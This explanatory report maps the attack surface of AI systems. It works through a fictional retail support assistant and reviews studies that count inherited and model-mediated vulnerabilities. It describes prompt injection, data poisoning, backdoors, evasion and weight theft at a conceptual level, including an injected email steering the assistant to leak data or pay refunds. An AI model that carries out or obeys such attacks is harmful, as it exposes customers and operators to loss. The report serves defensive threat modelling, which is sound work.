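# The attack surface of AI systems: ordinary software flaws and attacks on training, interaction and runtime learning

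## What an attack surface is and how an AI system is built

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into the system, take something out of it or change it. The attack surface of a company's web server includes its login page, the network ports that accept connections, the channel through which updates arrive and an administrator with a laptop. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places these points on the boundary of a system or of one of its components, so a single database inside a larger system has its own attack surface.

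AI systems have such points too, since they are software running on hardware. They also have some that a web server lacks. Someone can tamper with the data a model learns from, or build an input that causes it to make a mistake. If the system keeps notes on its users, someone can plant a false note that affects its answers a week later.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, notes that people have tried to evade spam filters and manipulate recommendation algorithms for decades. By 2023, attacks on newer models had happened mostly in research settings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes demonstrations under real-world conditions and a steady rise in the attacks' sophistication and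 impact.

### The vocabulary of security

Musser and colleagues define a vulnerability, or flaw, as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-handling group at Carnegie Mellon University. A security policy is a rule about who may do what. A written rule that only payroll staff may open salary files is explicit. The rule that a photo viewer should not mail its owner's documents to a stranger is usually implicit, because hardly anyone writes it down.

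The definition is broad enough to cover a programming mistake, a careless setting, a design decision, an unforeseen interaction between two systems or a change in the world outside. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the main public list of flaws, gives the example of some older cryptographic algorithms that became insecure because computers grew faster. This breadth matters for AI because a model can do exactly what its training shaped it to do and still let someone break a policy.

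Security protects three properties of information, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) defines in law. Confidentiality means enforcing authorised limits on who may see or share information. Integrity means guarding information against improper changes and destruction. Availability means that people can reach and use information reliably and on time. A hospital's AI assistant breaches confidentiality if it reveals one patient's record to another. An attacker who gets it to report the wrong dose compromises its integrity, and one who puts it out of service with a flood of computationally demanding requests compromises its availability.

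The CVE Program uses the same three properties to define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to the detriment of at least one of them. Vassilev and colleagues also use the three, although researchers who attack machine learning tend to say "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add another attacker aim, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Misuse clearly breaks a policy, but it is harder to say whether it damages any of the three properties when the forbidden answer contains no secret and the service keeps running.

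An exploit is the method an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability, often with malicious software. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*, a trade-press definition, distinguishes between the flaw, the exploit and the attack. This distinction is useful because a flaw can exist in a product for years before anyone works out how to exploit it.

A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fixes from mitigations. A fix means installing a patch or retiring the vulnerable system, while a mitigation leaves the vulnerable code in place and reduces the harm, for instance by filtering what reaches it. Owners of AI systems may have to rely on mitigation, because removing a flaw from a model can require retraining it.

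A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not know about, or have not yet fixed when an attacker uses it. Definitions vary. NIST's definition of a *zero day attack* requires a previously unknown flaw in hardware, software or firmware, the software built into a device. In Google's yearly review, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a flaw only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. They tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 the year before, and 43 of the 90 were in products for businesses. The count covers only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed, so it does not show how many unknown flaws exist. Once a zero-day becomes public, security people call it an n-day, and attackers can keep using it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

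Three public schemes describe software flaws. CVE numbers (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identify individual flaws in particular products. CWE classes (Common Weakness Enumeration) name types of weakness. *New to CWE*, from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the scheme, gives the example of a password written into a product's source code, where administrators cannot change it. CVSS scores (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

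The severity scores that NIST publishes do not measure risk. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, they describe the innate features of a flaw and leave out how much damage it would do in a particular organisation. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how flaws are usually recorded. Whoever found the flaw asks an authorised body for a CVE number, and NIST then adds a CWE class and, if nobody has supplied one, a CVSS score in its National Vulnerability Database. Since April 2026 NIST has given priority to flaws with known exploitation, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in critical software. Other flaws wait, because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). A missing score is therefore no sign that a flaw is mild, and a missing CVE number is only weak evidence of it, since whole categories of vulnerability, such as wrongly set file permissions,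 seldom receive one.

### From raw data to a running system

An AI model consists of its trained parameters and the computation they define. The parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus the software, hardware, data, tools and people around it. Musser and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, and count physical sensors, hand-written rules and the software that prepares the input as parts of the system.

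A chain of shops might want an AI assistant to answer its customers' questions. The assistant goes through a long development before the first customer uses it, and most of that development takes place outside the company.

Building an AI system begins with data. A large language model, which produces text, learns from an enormous amount of writing, much of which developers collect from public websites. Anyone who can alter those sites therefore has an opportunity to attack the model.

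In pre-training, the first phase of training, a program shows the model a stretch of text and compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet work well as an assistant and may readily produce harmful material.

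Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller amount of better data. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its developers first trained it on examples of the answers they wanted. People then compared alternative outputs, and the developers trained a second model on those comparisons to predict human preferences. They used the second model's scores as the reward in a last round of training. The shop chain may fine-tune the result again on questions about its own products, and bad data can get in during any of these rounds.

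The developer saves the finished parameters as one or more files that other software can load. Some developers publish these files for anyone to download and modify. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that customers' programs send requests to. An attacker who has the files can study and alter the parameters directly, while one who has only API access can usually just send inputs and see what comes back.

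Running a trained model is called inference. An inference engine loads the file and computes the output that answers a question. This mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which accelerator chips such as graphics processors do far faster than general-purpose processors. These chips are expensive, so one machine often handles requests from many customers at once.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The shop chain wants its assistant to look up orders, so its engineers connect it to tools. They also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the customer's message. They may add retrieval-augmented generation, in which ordinary software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. Or they may build an agent, in which software carries out an action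 specified in the model's output, such as a database query, and returns the result to the model as new input, repeating this until the task is complete.

The last part is what the system keeps. It may store a note that a customer prefers email, or collect customers' ratings of its answers, which the company later uses to adjust the model. What a deployed system carries from one session to the next is called persistent state, which includes the document collection and the settings as well as the notes.

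Website authors, a model developer, a cloud provider and the shop chain all contributed to this assistant. Vassilev and colleagues observe that work on generative AI is divided among organisations more than work on older predictive AI. A flaw in the assistant may therefore come from a party the shop chain has never dealt with.

This is why "the AI has a vulnerability" is too vague a finding to act on. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE Program, a working group believed that most problems arise in how people apply AI models and fewer in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which makes accelerator chips and much of the software for them, similarly argues that a CVE number usually belongs to the framework or application that loads a model. The CVE Program's rules are less definite. They forbid the bodies that issue CVE numbers from deciding whether to issue one based solely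 on the fact that a product uses AI, but otherwise leave much to their judgment.

### Four places of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and they leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security. An assessment of a whole system has to include the platform. Attacks after deployment also need different repairs depending on whether their effect disappears when the conversation closes or the system stays altered. The four places of attack are therefore inherited hardware and software, training, interaction, and runtime learning.

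An inherited flaw is a conventional hardware or software vulnerability that an attacker can exploit without the model doing anything. Spring and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's library for building and running models. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Buffer overflows long predate modern machine learning, and the TensorFlow flaw has an ordinary CVE number.

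Attacks on training change what the model learns. Suppose a spammer slips misleading messages into a public collection, and a company then trains a spam filter on it. The filter will be worse at telling spam from ordinary mail. This is called data poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues trace its use against spam filters back to 2008.

In an attack through interaction, the attacker manipulates the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. One type is evasion, in which small changes to images have caused vision models to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Language models have a similar problem called prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator.

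Runtime learning is any change in a deployed system's later behaviour that results from the data it receives in use. For example, an online shop's recommendation system may learn from clicks. If a seller uses fake accounts to click on one product, the system can start showing that product to real customers, and will keep doing so after the fake accounts log off.

The last three differ in timing. Training covers everything before release, interaction covers effects that end with the session, and runtime learning covers effects that outlast the session. Release here means when the system under assessment goes into use, so the shop chain's own fine-tuning before launch counts as training, even if the developer published the underlying model a year earlier.

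The effects meant here are those on the system's behaviour, and the damage may last much longer. If a prompt injection gets the assistant to send a customer's address to a stranger, the leak is permanent, but the assistant itself is unchanged, so the attack falls under interaction. If the injected text also leads the assistant to save a false note that affects its answers the following week, that part of the attack falls under runtime learning.

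The same attack can fall into different categories depending on how the system is designed. A spam filter that learns only once, before release, can be poisoned during training. If its owner retrains it every night on the day's mail, misleading messages reach it through runtime learning instead. Musser and colleagues cite such continuously updated models as one reason some flaws are short-lived, since the model in service may have changed since it was tested.

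A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, so the attacker usually has to influence both the training and a later input. This makes backdoors hard to classify. They belong under training because training introduces the behaviour, and because someone who watches only the deployed system may never see the trigger.

An attacker can exploit an inherited flaw at any point on this timeline, from the machines that train a model to the server that runs it years later. The distinguishing feature of these flaws is that exploiting them requires no output or decision from the model. A single incident can also involve two places. An intruder who enters a storage server through an unpatched flaw and alters the training data there has used an inherited flaw to attack training. Installing the patch closes the way in but does not repair the altered data or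 any model that has already learned from it.

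## Listing what to protect and where attackers can reach it

Before testing a system, an assessor needs to list what is worth protecting, who can reach it and what they could do with that access, because anything left out will probably go untested. Security specialists call this threat modelling.

From here on, this report uses an invented example, the shop chain's finished support assistant. The company's engineers took a language model that anyone can download and fine-tuned it on past support tickets. An open-source inference engine runs it on rented graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant reads customers' emails, can issue refunds and keeps notes on customers. Every month the company retrains it on conversations that customers have rated.

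### Starting from attacks or from assets

One way to find where attackers can reach a system is to start with known attacks. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue breaks attacks on AI into steps, from the attacker's first reconnaissance to the final damage. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) sums up the assessor's question as "How can this attack be performed on my design?" For each step of the attack, the assessor looks for a weakness that would make it possible. If every step is possible, the attack counts as a threat.

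Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at the chipmaker Intel think this approach will not keep up with new attacks, because the assessor has to go back through the whole system for each one. The assessor also cannot inspect many of the steps, such as the training of a model that somebody else built.

They propose starting from assets, meaning anything valuable enough to need protection. Some assets, such as encryption keys, are valuable only because they protect others. They list eight types of asset in AI systems: inputs, outputs, details that accompany outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the settings that govern design and training, the criteria for checking a model, and the results of those checks. The list includes the results because a report on a model's weak spots would help an attacker.

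For each asset, the assessor records what an attacker could do to it, on a scale that is finer than confidentiality, integrity and availability:

- An attacker may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer something about it indirectly, or only observe when and how often the system uses it.
- An attacker may be able to change it freely, change it within limits, influence it through a related asset, or contribute new material without seeing the rest.
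- An attacker may be able to withhold it from its rightful users.

Write access without read access is unusually important in AI systems. Someone who emails the support assistant adds text to the model's input without seeing the system prompt or the customer notes. Prompt injection and some data poisoning require only this kind of access.

The assessor then compares this record with a list of attacks and the minimum capabilities each one requires. For a backdoor attack, for example, an attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to a later input. Any customer of the support assistant can do both, because the company trains on customers' conversations and the assistant reads their emails. The assessor therefore adds backdoors to the list of things to test, although the company's filtering might stop them.

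The assessor treats parts that come from outside the same way, except that he or she writes down an assumption and a reason for it. The reasons Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept are the producer's reputation, the amount of outside research on the model, and records of where the model came from. Reputation is probably the weakest of these, since intruders can tamper with a respected developer's files without the developer noticing.

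The main advantage of this method is that the assessor can reuse the record. When researchers publish a new attack, the assessor compares its requirements with the existing record instead of having to analyse the system again.

There is still little evidence for the method. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate it with a document-retrieval system and a programming agent, but they do not test whether teams that use it find more flaws. In the retrieval system, they concluded that the documents and the database were well protected and that the filter around the language model was the weak point. An attack catalogue would probably have led to the same conclusion, because getting past such filters is one of the best-known attacks on language models. The worked examples also mostly use plain categories such as read and write, so they barely test the finer scale.

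Starting from a catalogue of attacks brings in techniques that an assessor might never think of. The catalogue also keeps the steps of an attack in order, which helps in planning a realistic test and deciding where to place alarms. The asset-centred method needs a catalogue too, to compare with its record of assets. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues themselves recommend combining the two methods. For the support assistant, it makes sense to list the assets first and then go through the known attacks to find anything missing from the list.

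### Describing the attacker

Whether a system can be attacked depends on who is attacking. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

For predictive models, they distinguish five kinds of access and one restriction. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The restriction applies to some attacks on training data, where the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose the labels that tell the model what they are.

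An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box (complete) to black-box (little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees), with grey-box covering anything in between. White-box attackers are rare, but testing against them shows how well a defence works in the worst case.

The support assistant's attackers have grey-box knowledge of it. They can download and study the original model, but they don't have the fine-tuned version or the tickets used to train it. A test that gives the tester only a chat window would therefore understate what these attackers can do.

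An assessor can use these dimensions to turn a vague worry into something testable. One attacker might be a fraudster who wants undeserved refunds, can send emails and knows the original model. Another might be an employee who wants to sell customer data and doesn't need to trick the model, because they can already open the ticket database.

### How long the list for one asset can get

The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) studied only the theft of the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced AI models. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 routes attackers could take to the weights, in nine categories. They chose the routes based on evidence of use in a real attack or on experts' judgement that a route was real or likely.

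The 38 routes include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, job candidates planted by a rival, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and an extra copy of the weights left in a less secure place. Only five are in the category for attacks specific to AI. Two of these, flaws in machine-learning software and tampering with its supply chain, are ordinary software problems in a new setting. The other three depend on the model's outputs: prompts that cause the system to run code, reconstruction of the parameters from the model's answers, and training of an imitation on those answers.

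A count of routes does not show how likely each one is, and the experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain. Still, an assessor who tested only the model would miss most of the list. Strong security in one category also cannot make up for a gap in another; for example, good encryption on the main server does not protect a forgotten copy elsewhere.

RAND also defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

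| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately | Modern platforms, access controls and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Good practice everywhere, with few and closely watched copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Far less access to the weights, and two independent layers of security |
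| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from all outside networks except in production use, and eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An ordinary company is more likely to aim for SL2, which does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

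The shop chain has no reason to guard the downloaded model against theft, since anyone can download it. It does have reason to guard the fine-tuned version, because models memorise some of their training data. Here that data is customers' tickets, so a thief might recover personal details from the parameters. For the support assistant, RAND's 38 routes cover only the theft of this fine-tuned file. They leave out data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not lead to running code.

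### A map of the support assistant

The table below lists the assistant's main assets. An entry point is any place where an attacker could reach an asset. A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

| Asset | Entry points | Trust boundary | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | The developer's training data, the download site | Download site to company storage | Model developer, download site |
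| Past tickets | Old customer messages, staff accounts | Customers' text to training data | Shop chain; customers wrote much of the text |
| Fine-tuned model | Storage, backups, stray copies, training scripts | Training machines to live servers | Shop chain |
| Inference engine | Its public code, the libraries it uses, its network connections | Outside code and requests to company servers | Open-source project (code), shop chain (version and settings) |
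| Rented GPUs | The cloud account, other tenants, the provider's staff | Between tenants, and between provider and tenant | Cloud provider |
| System prompt and settings | Staff accounts, the update process | Staff tools to the live assistant | Shop chain |
| Incoming email | Any email account in the world | The public to the model's input | Senders |
| Refund tool | The model's output, the tool's password | Model output to the payment system | Shop chain, payment company |
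| Customer notes | Conversations, the notes database | One session to the next, and one customer to another | Shop chain; customers influence the content |
| Rated conversations | Messages and ratings | Live use to next month's training | Shop chain; customers supply the content |
| Logs and test results | Staff accounts, monitoring services | Live system to the people who watch it | Shop chain, any monitoring supplier |

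Customers and other outsiders supply material for four of these assets: the tickets, the emails, the notes and the rated conversations. Only the emails look like an obvious way in. The refund tool is on the list because it lets the model's output cross the boundary into the payment system and move money, whereas a mistaken answer is usually just an annoyance.

### What maps leave out

A common mistake is to map only the model, the question and the answer. Testers with such a map may spend weeks on clever prompts without looking at the cloud account or at flaws in the inference engine. The map also leaves out the refund tool, where much of the damage would occur.

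Other maps cover everything the company runs but omit the outside suppliers in the table's last column. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that companies often have little information about how these suppliers built or checked their products. RAND expects an organisation at SL3 to monitor and secure its entire supply chain, including air conditioners.

Stored state is easy to miss even with a good method. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count earlier conversations as part of the model's input. An assessor who files the customer notes under that heading may check how a false note affects one answer but overlook that it will affect every later answer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also treat the parameters as read-only in their summary of the deployment stage. This is true while the assistant answers an email but misleading over a month, because retraining on rated conversations produces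 new parameters. Elsewhere in their account of that stage, they include data collection for retraining, so the method can handle the problem if the assessor follows the data far enough.

A practical safeguard is to trace a single email through the whole system and check at each stop what keeps a copy, for how long, and what will read it next. In the support assistant, that email may end up in a note, a log and next month's training data.

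### Who is responsible for a flaw

Who controls an asset and who should deal with its flaws are separate questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about responsibility between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems, their development tools and their hardware. Participants rated responsibility only for risks they said they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in these security vulnerabilities.

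The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most risks. They considered users and members of the public the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible.

One participant strongly objected to the group's view that model developers are primarily responsible for security flaws, and argued that the vulnerability lies in the surrounding system, so the organisation that deploys the model has to manage it. Another participant noted that language models process all prompts the same way, whether they come from an administrator or a user, and concluded that only safeguards outside the model can help. This also suggests that the deployer is responsible, although this participant expected such safeguards to fail sometimes.

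The disagreement arose partly because Saeri and colleagues asked for one rating that combined who should act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. For the support assistant, these can be different parties. The model's developer can train it to resist injected instructions, but only the shop chain can cap the size of a refund, and only the cloud provider can repair the isolation between its tenants. The shop chain also has two of the study's roles, since it deploys the assistant and develops a specialised model by fine-tuning it.

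An assessor therefore needs to identify who is responsible for each row of the table. For some rows, the shop chain won't be able to compel anyone to act. The project behind the inference engine, for instance, may have no obligation to the chain, so the chain needs its own plan for limiting the damage until a patch arrives.

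## Separating ordinary software flaws from flaws that work through the model

An assessor can sort most flaws in an AI system by asking whether an attacker could exploit them if the model never ran. If so, the flaw is inherited, and ordinary security staff can test for it with the model switched off. If the attack needs the model to produce an output or make a decision, the flaw is model-mediated, and tests have to cover what the model might produce.

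Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, make the same distinction and give examples of both kinds of flaw. Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running models, had a flaw in how it loaded one type of model file (CVE-2024-11394). Loading the file rebuilt the program objects stored in it, a step called deserialisation. A malicious file could run an attacker's code during that step, before the model had answered anything. The flaw is therefore inherited, and deserialisation flaws were common long before language models.

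LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software, had a different problem in a component for mathematical questions (CVE-2023-29374). The model wrote a calculation as code, and the component ran it. An attacker who could get the model to write harmful code could therefore get that code run. This flaw is model-mediated because there would have been no code to run without the model.

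A component's name is a poor guide to whether its flaws are inherited or model-mediated. Ma and colleagues count a flaw in the vLLM inference engine (CVE-2025-9141) as model-mediated, though an assessor might expect all of an inference engine's flaws to be inherited. The flaw was in the code that reads tool requests out of the model's output. They describe three ways a model can take part in an attack: it may write code or a database query that other software runs, choose a tool or fill in the tool's settings, or produce output that other software displays or interprets carelessly.

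The support assistant's refund tool could have either kind of flaw. The flaw is inherited if anyone on the company network can call the tool without a password, and model-mediated if the tool pays out whatever amount appears in the model's output.

Developers can often fix a flaw that works through the model by repairing ordinary code, even if the model stays as easy to steer as before. Ma and colleagues found a software patch for every such flaw in their collection. In these cases, the attack depends on both a model that an attacker can steer and ordinary code that trusts the model's output.

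### Four ways in which a model's flaws are different

Musser and colleagues list four differences between flaws in AI models and ordinary software flaws.

A model's flaws usually come from a complicated interaction between its training data and the training algorithm. Nobody can trace a vision model's misreading of a stop sign to one parameter, the way a programmer can often trace a buffer overflow to a line of code. Such flaws are hard to predict before training is complete, and developers cannot test every input a user might send.

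Flaws that work through the model are also harder to patch. A patch may require retraining, which can be expensive, may not fix the flaw, and may make the model worse at its normal job. Musser and colleagues expect that companies will therefore keep some systems online with known flaws.

A flaw may also exist in only one copy of a model, or disappear when the company updates it. If a company fine-tunes separate copies for many devices, each copy may have different flaws. Defences may also work on only some copies or stop working after an update. A published attack on the model that the shop chain downloaded may or may not work on the fine-tuned version, so the chain has to test its own copy.

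Finally, people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. Researchers define an adversarial example as an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. By that definition, a person who puts on sunglasses to confuse a face-recognition system has attacked it, though most people wouldn't call that an attack. The same question arises when customers exaggerate their distress to get a refund from the support assistant. Human staff hear such stories too, and nobody reports them as security incidents. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of deciding what counts as a flaw is not unique to AI.

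These differences apply to evasion and poisoning more than to the LangChain flaw, which had an identifiable piece of faulty code and an ordinary patch. They come from a July 2022 workshop, before companies commonly connected language models to tools. The participants did not think the differences justified a separate system for handling AI flaws, and they favoured extending existing processes such as CVE numbering. But they warned companies against handing the work to their current security teams without more training and resources.

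### The case for worrying about conventional software

Schneier (2020), a cryptographer and security writer, argued in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that most attackers would not bother attacking the model itself. In one well-known experiment, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a vision system recognised as a gun from every angle. Schneier pointed out that an intruder could much more easily break into the system and swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", which would work even if no such object could fool the model. Likewise, an attacker can try to copy a model by sending it carefully chosen questions, but breaking into the computer that stores it is easier.

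Schneier based this on the history of cryptography. Academics have found many mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, but attackers outside universities mostly bypass the cipher, because the software, computers and people around it are much less secure.

He also saw limits to the comparison. Machine learning is far less mathematically sound than cryptography. Attacking a model through its normal inputs also means using the system as intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network and may work on many targets at once. Even so, he expected models to become more secure as the science improved, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest part.

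The argument depends on which attack is easiest. It is convincing when the attacker wants to steal a file, and it fits RAND's finding that only five of 38 routes to a model's weights are specific to AI. It is weaker for the support assistant, where an attacker who wants an undeserved refund can send an email, which is easier than breaking into a system. Schneier's examples were misclassified objects, stolen models and recovered training data, and he was not writing about models that read strangers' messages and act on them.

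### How often each kind appears in public records

Ma and colleagues searched three public vulnerability databases for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 records. Five researchers labelled each record independently, tracing how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation, and then discussed their disagreements. They judged that 2,772 records were unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were ordinary flaws in language-model software and 41 were flaws that depended on the model. They excluded doubtful cases from the 41, so the true number may be slightly higher.

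For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices about flaws in software packages. Their keyword search found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related products. They excluded 35 about packages with no real connection to language models and drew 100 at random from the other 260.

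Two of them then labelled the 100 advisories by hand, using a 2025 list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 had more than one. The most common label was supply chain, which applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe, applied to 20, and prompt injection applied to 18. Ten advisories had both excessive agency and prompt injection labels, so 28 had at least one of the two.

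A third count covers far more records in less detail. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and the rest were "adversarial AI", meaning attacks aimed at the AI itself.

| Study | Records | What counts as working through the model | Share of all records | Share of AI-related records |
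|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 on 230 components | The attack cannot work without the model | 1.4% | 35% of 116 |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories on language-model software | A label of prompt injection or excessive agency | Not applicable | 28% of 100 |
| Maugeri | About 128,000 CVE records | A label of adversarial AI | 0.52% | About 33% |

The shares differ widely mainly because the studies use different denominators. Ma and colleagues started with every record for their 230 components, some of which are general computing software. Shifat and colleagues removed unrelated packages before sampling. When each count is divided by AI-related records only, all three shares are around a third.

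Some of this agreement is probably coincidental, because the definitions differ. Ma and colleagues required evidence that the attack needed the model. A label of excessive agency does not establish that, since it describes how a system exposes itself to harm. Maugeri's category follows NIST's catalogue of attacks, which includes evasion and poisoning, and AI agents did the labelling.

Ma and colleagues' 35% is also probably too high. They found only 75 ordinary flaws in language-model software from 2023 to 2025, while Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories on packages built for language models in about a year. Ma and colleagues must have left out many ordinary flaws that the other team would have included. They report that just 11 of the 1,229 flaws in an earlier collection, which covered the supply chain of language-model applications and reached back to 2008, needed the model.

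Most recorded flaws in AI software seem to be inherited, probably at least two-thirds of them. This only partly supports Schneier's prediction, because he was predicting attacks and these studies counted recorded flaws, many of which are never used in an attack.

### What the records leave out

The studies could count only recorded flaws, and the rules for recording flaws exclude most of what models do wrong. OpenAI (2025) issues CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its restrictions), hallucinations and other unwanted model behaviour. OpenAI also generally gives no number to a flaw on its own servers. A serious weakness in a hosted chatbot could therefore arise and be fixed without appearing in a database.

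NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this sort of exclusion. It proposes giving a model a CVE number only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem is particular to that model, so that a number would help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either condition. It compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, where the fault is in the application that let the query through.

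This rule is reasonable for a list meant to tell people what to patch. A CVE number for "attackers can trick this language model" would apply to every language model, so it wouldn't help anyone decide what to patch. But because of this rule, a short list of CVE numbers is no evidence that a model is hard to manipulate.

Poisoning is largely missing too. Ma and colleagues have no category for it, because they looked for attacks in which input to running software reaches a vulnerable operation. Shifat and colleagues labelled seven advisories as poisoning, but most of these concerned document-retrieval components, and the coding weakness that most often accompanied the label was unsafe deserialisation. NVIDIA would treat most poisoned data as a supply-chain problem handled outside the CVE system. It makes a possible exception for a deliberately backdoored model, because people can track the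 specific poisoned file.

Even flaws that qualify for a CVE number often have a label that doesn't show the model's role. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, publishes a searchable copy of the CVE list. In early December 2026, its page on the weakness class for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed only 32 records. At least one seems misclassified, because it describes how IBM's operating system IBM i calls a software library. By contrast, if 18% of Shifat and colleagues' 260 advisories involved prompt injection, there were about 47 in roughly a year on GitHub alone.

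This may change. CVE Board minutes from October 2025 describe a draft playbook on when prompt injection and similar problems should receive a number.

Companies' private tests give some idea of what public databases miss, since those databases cover closed systems worst. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two tests in which security specialists tried, with permission, to break into proprietary agents. The problems they found often came from weak safeguards against prompt injection. Two tests are too few to show how common such problems are.

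OWASP's ranking also differs from the label counts in Shifat and colleagues' sample. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list has prompt injection first and excessive agency third. Supply chain, by far the most common label in the sample, is not in the top three. The ranking and the counts are compatible, because a rare flaw can be a bigger risk than a common one.

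### Severity and difficulty of repair

Of the 41 model-mediated flaws that Ma and colleagues collected, 21 (51.2%) were rated critical, the highest severity level. They report a lower share for ordinary flaws, but the size of the gap differs between their abstract and main text.

The high share does not mean that half of all model-mediated flaws are critical. In 20 of the 41 flaws, software ran code or expressions that the model had written, which can give an attacker control of the machine. Flaws that only cause a model to write something offensive or false rarely receive a CVE number, so they could do little to lower the share. With only 41 flaws, reclassifying one would move the share by more than two percentage points.

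Ma and colleagues then tested how well AI could repair the flaws, using all 20 pairings of five automated repair tools with four language models. Each pairing received the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw. A patch counted as a success only if the software still built, withstood several variants of the attack and kept its normal functions.

On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws and 36.6% of the ordinary flaws in language-model software. The average hides a lot of variation:

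| Tool and model | Model-mediated flaws repaired | Ordinary flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex | 54% | 56% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | 29% | 52% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-5.2-Codex | 46% | 49% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4o | 7% | 21% |

The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, did almost equally well on both kinds. This suggests the gap may shrink as models improve, although other tools using the same model still had a large gap.

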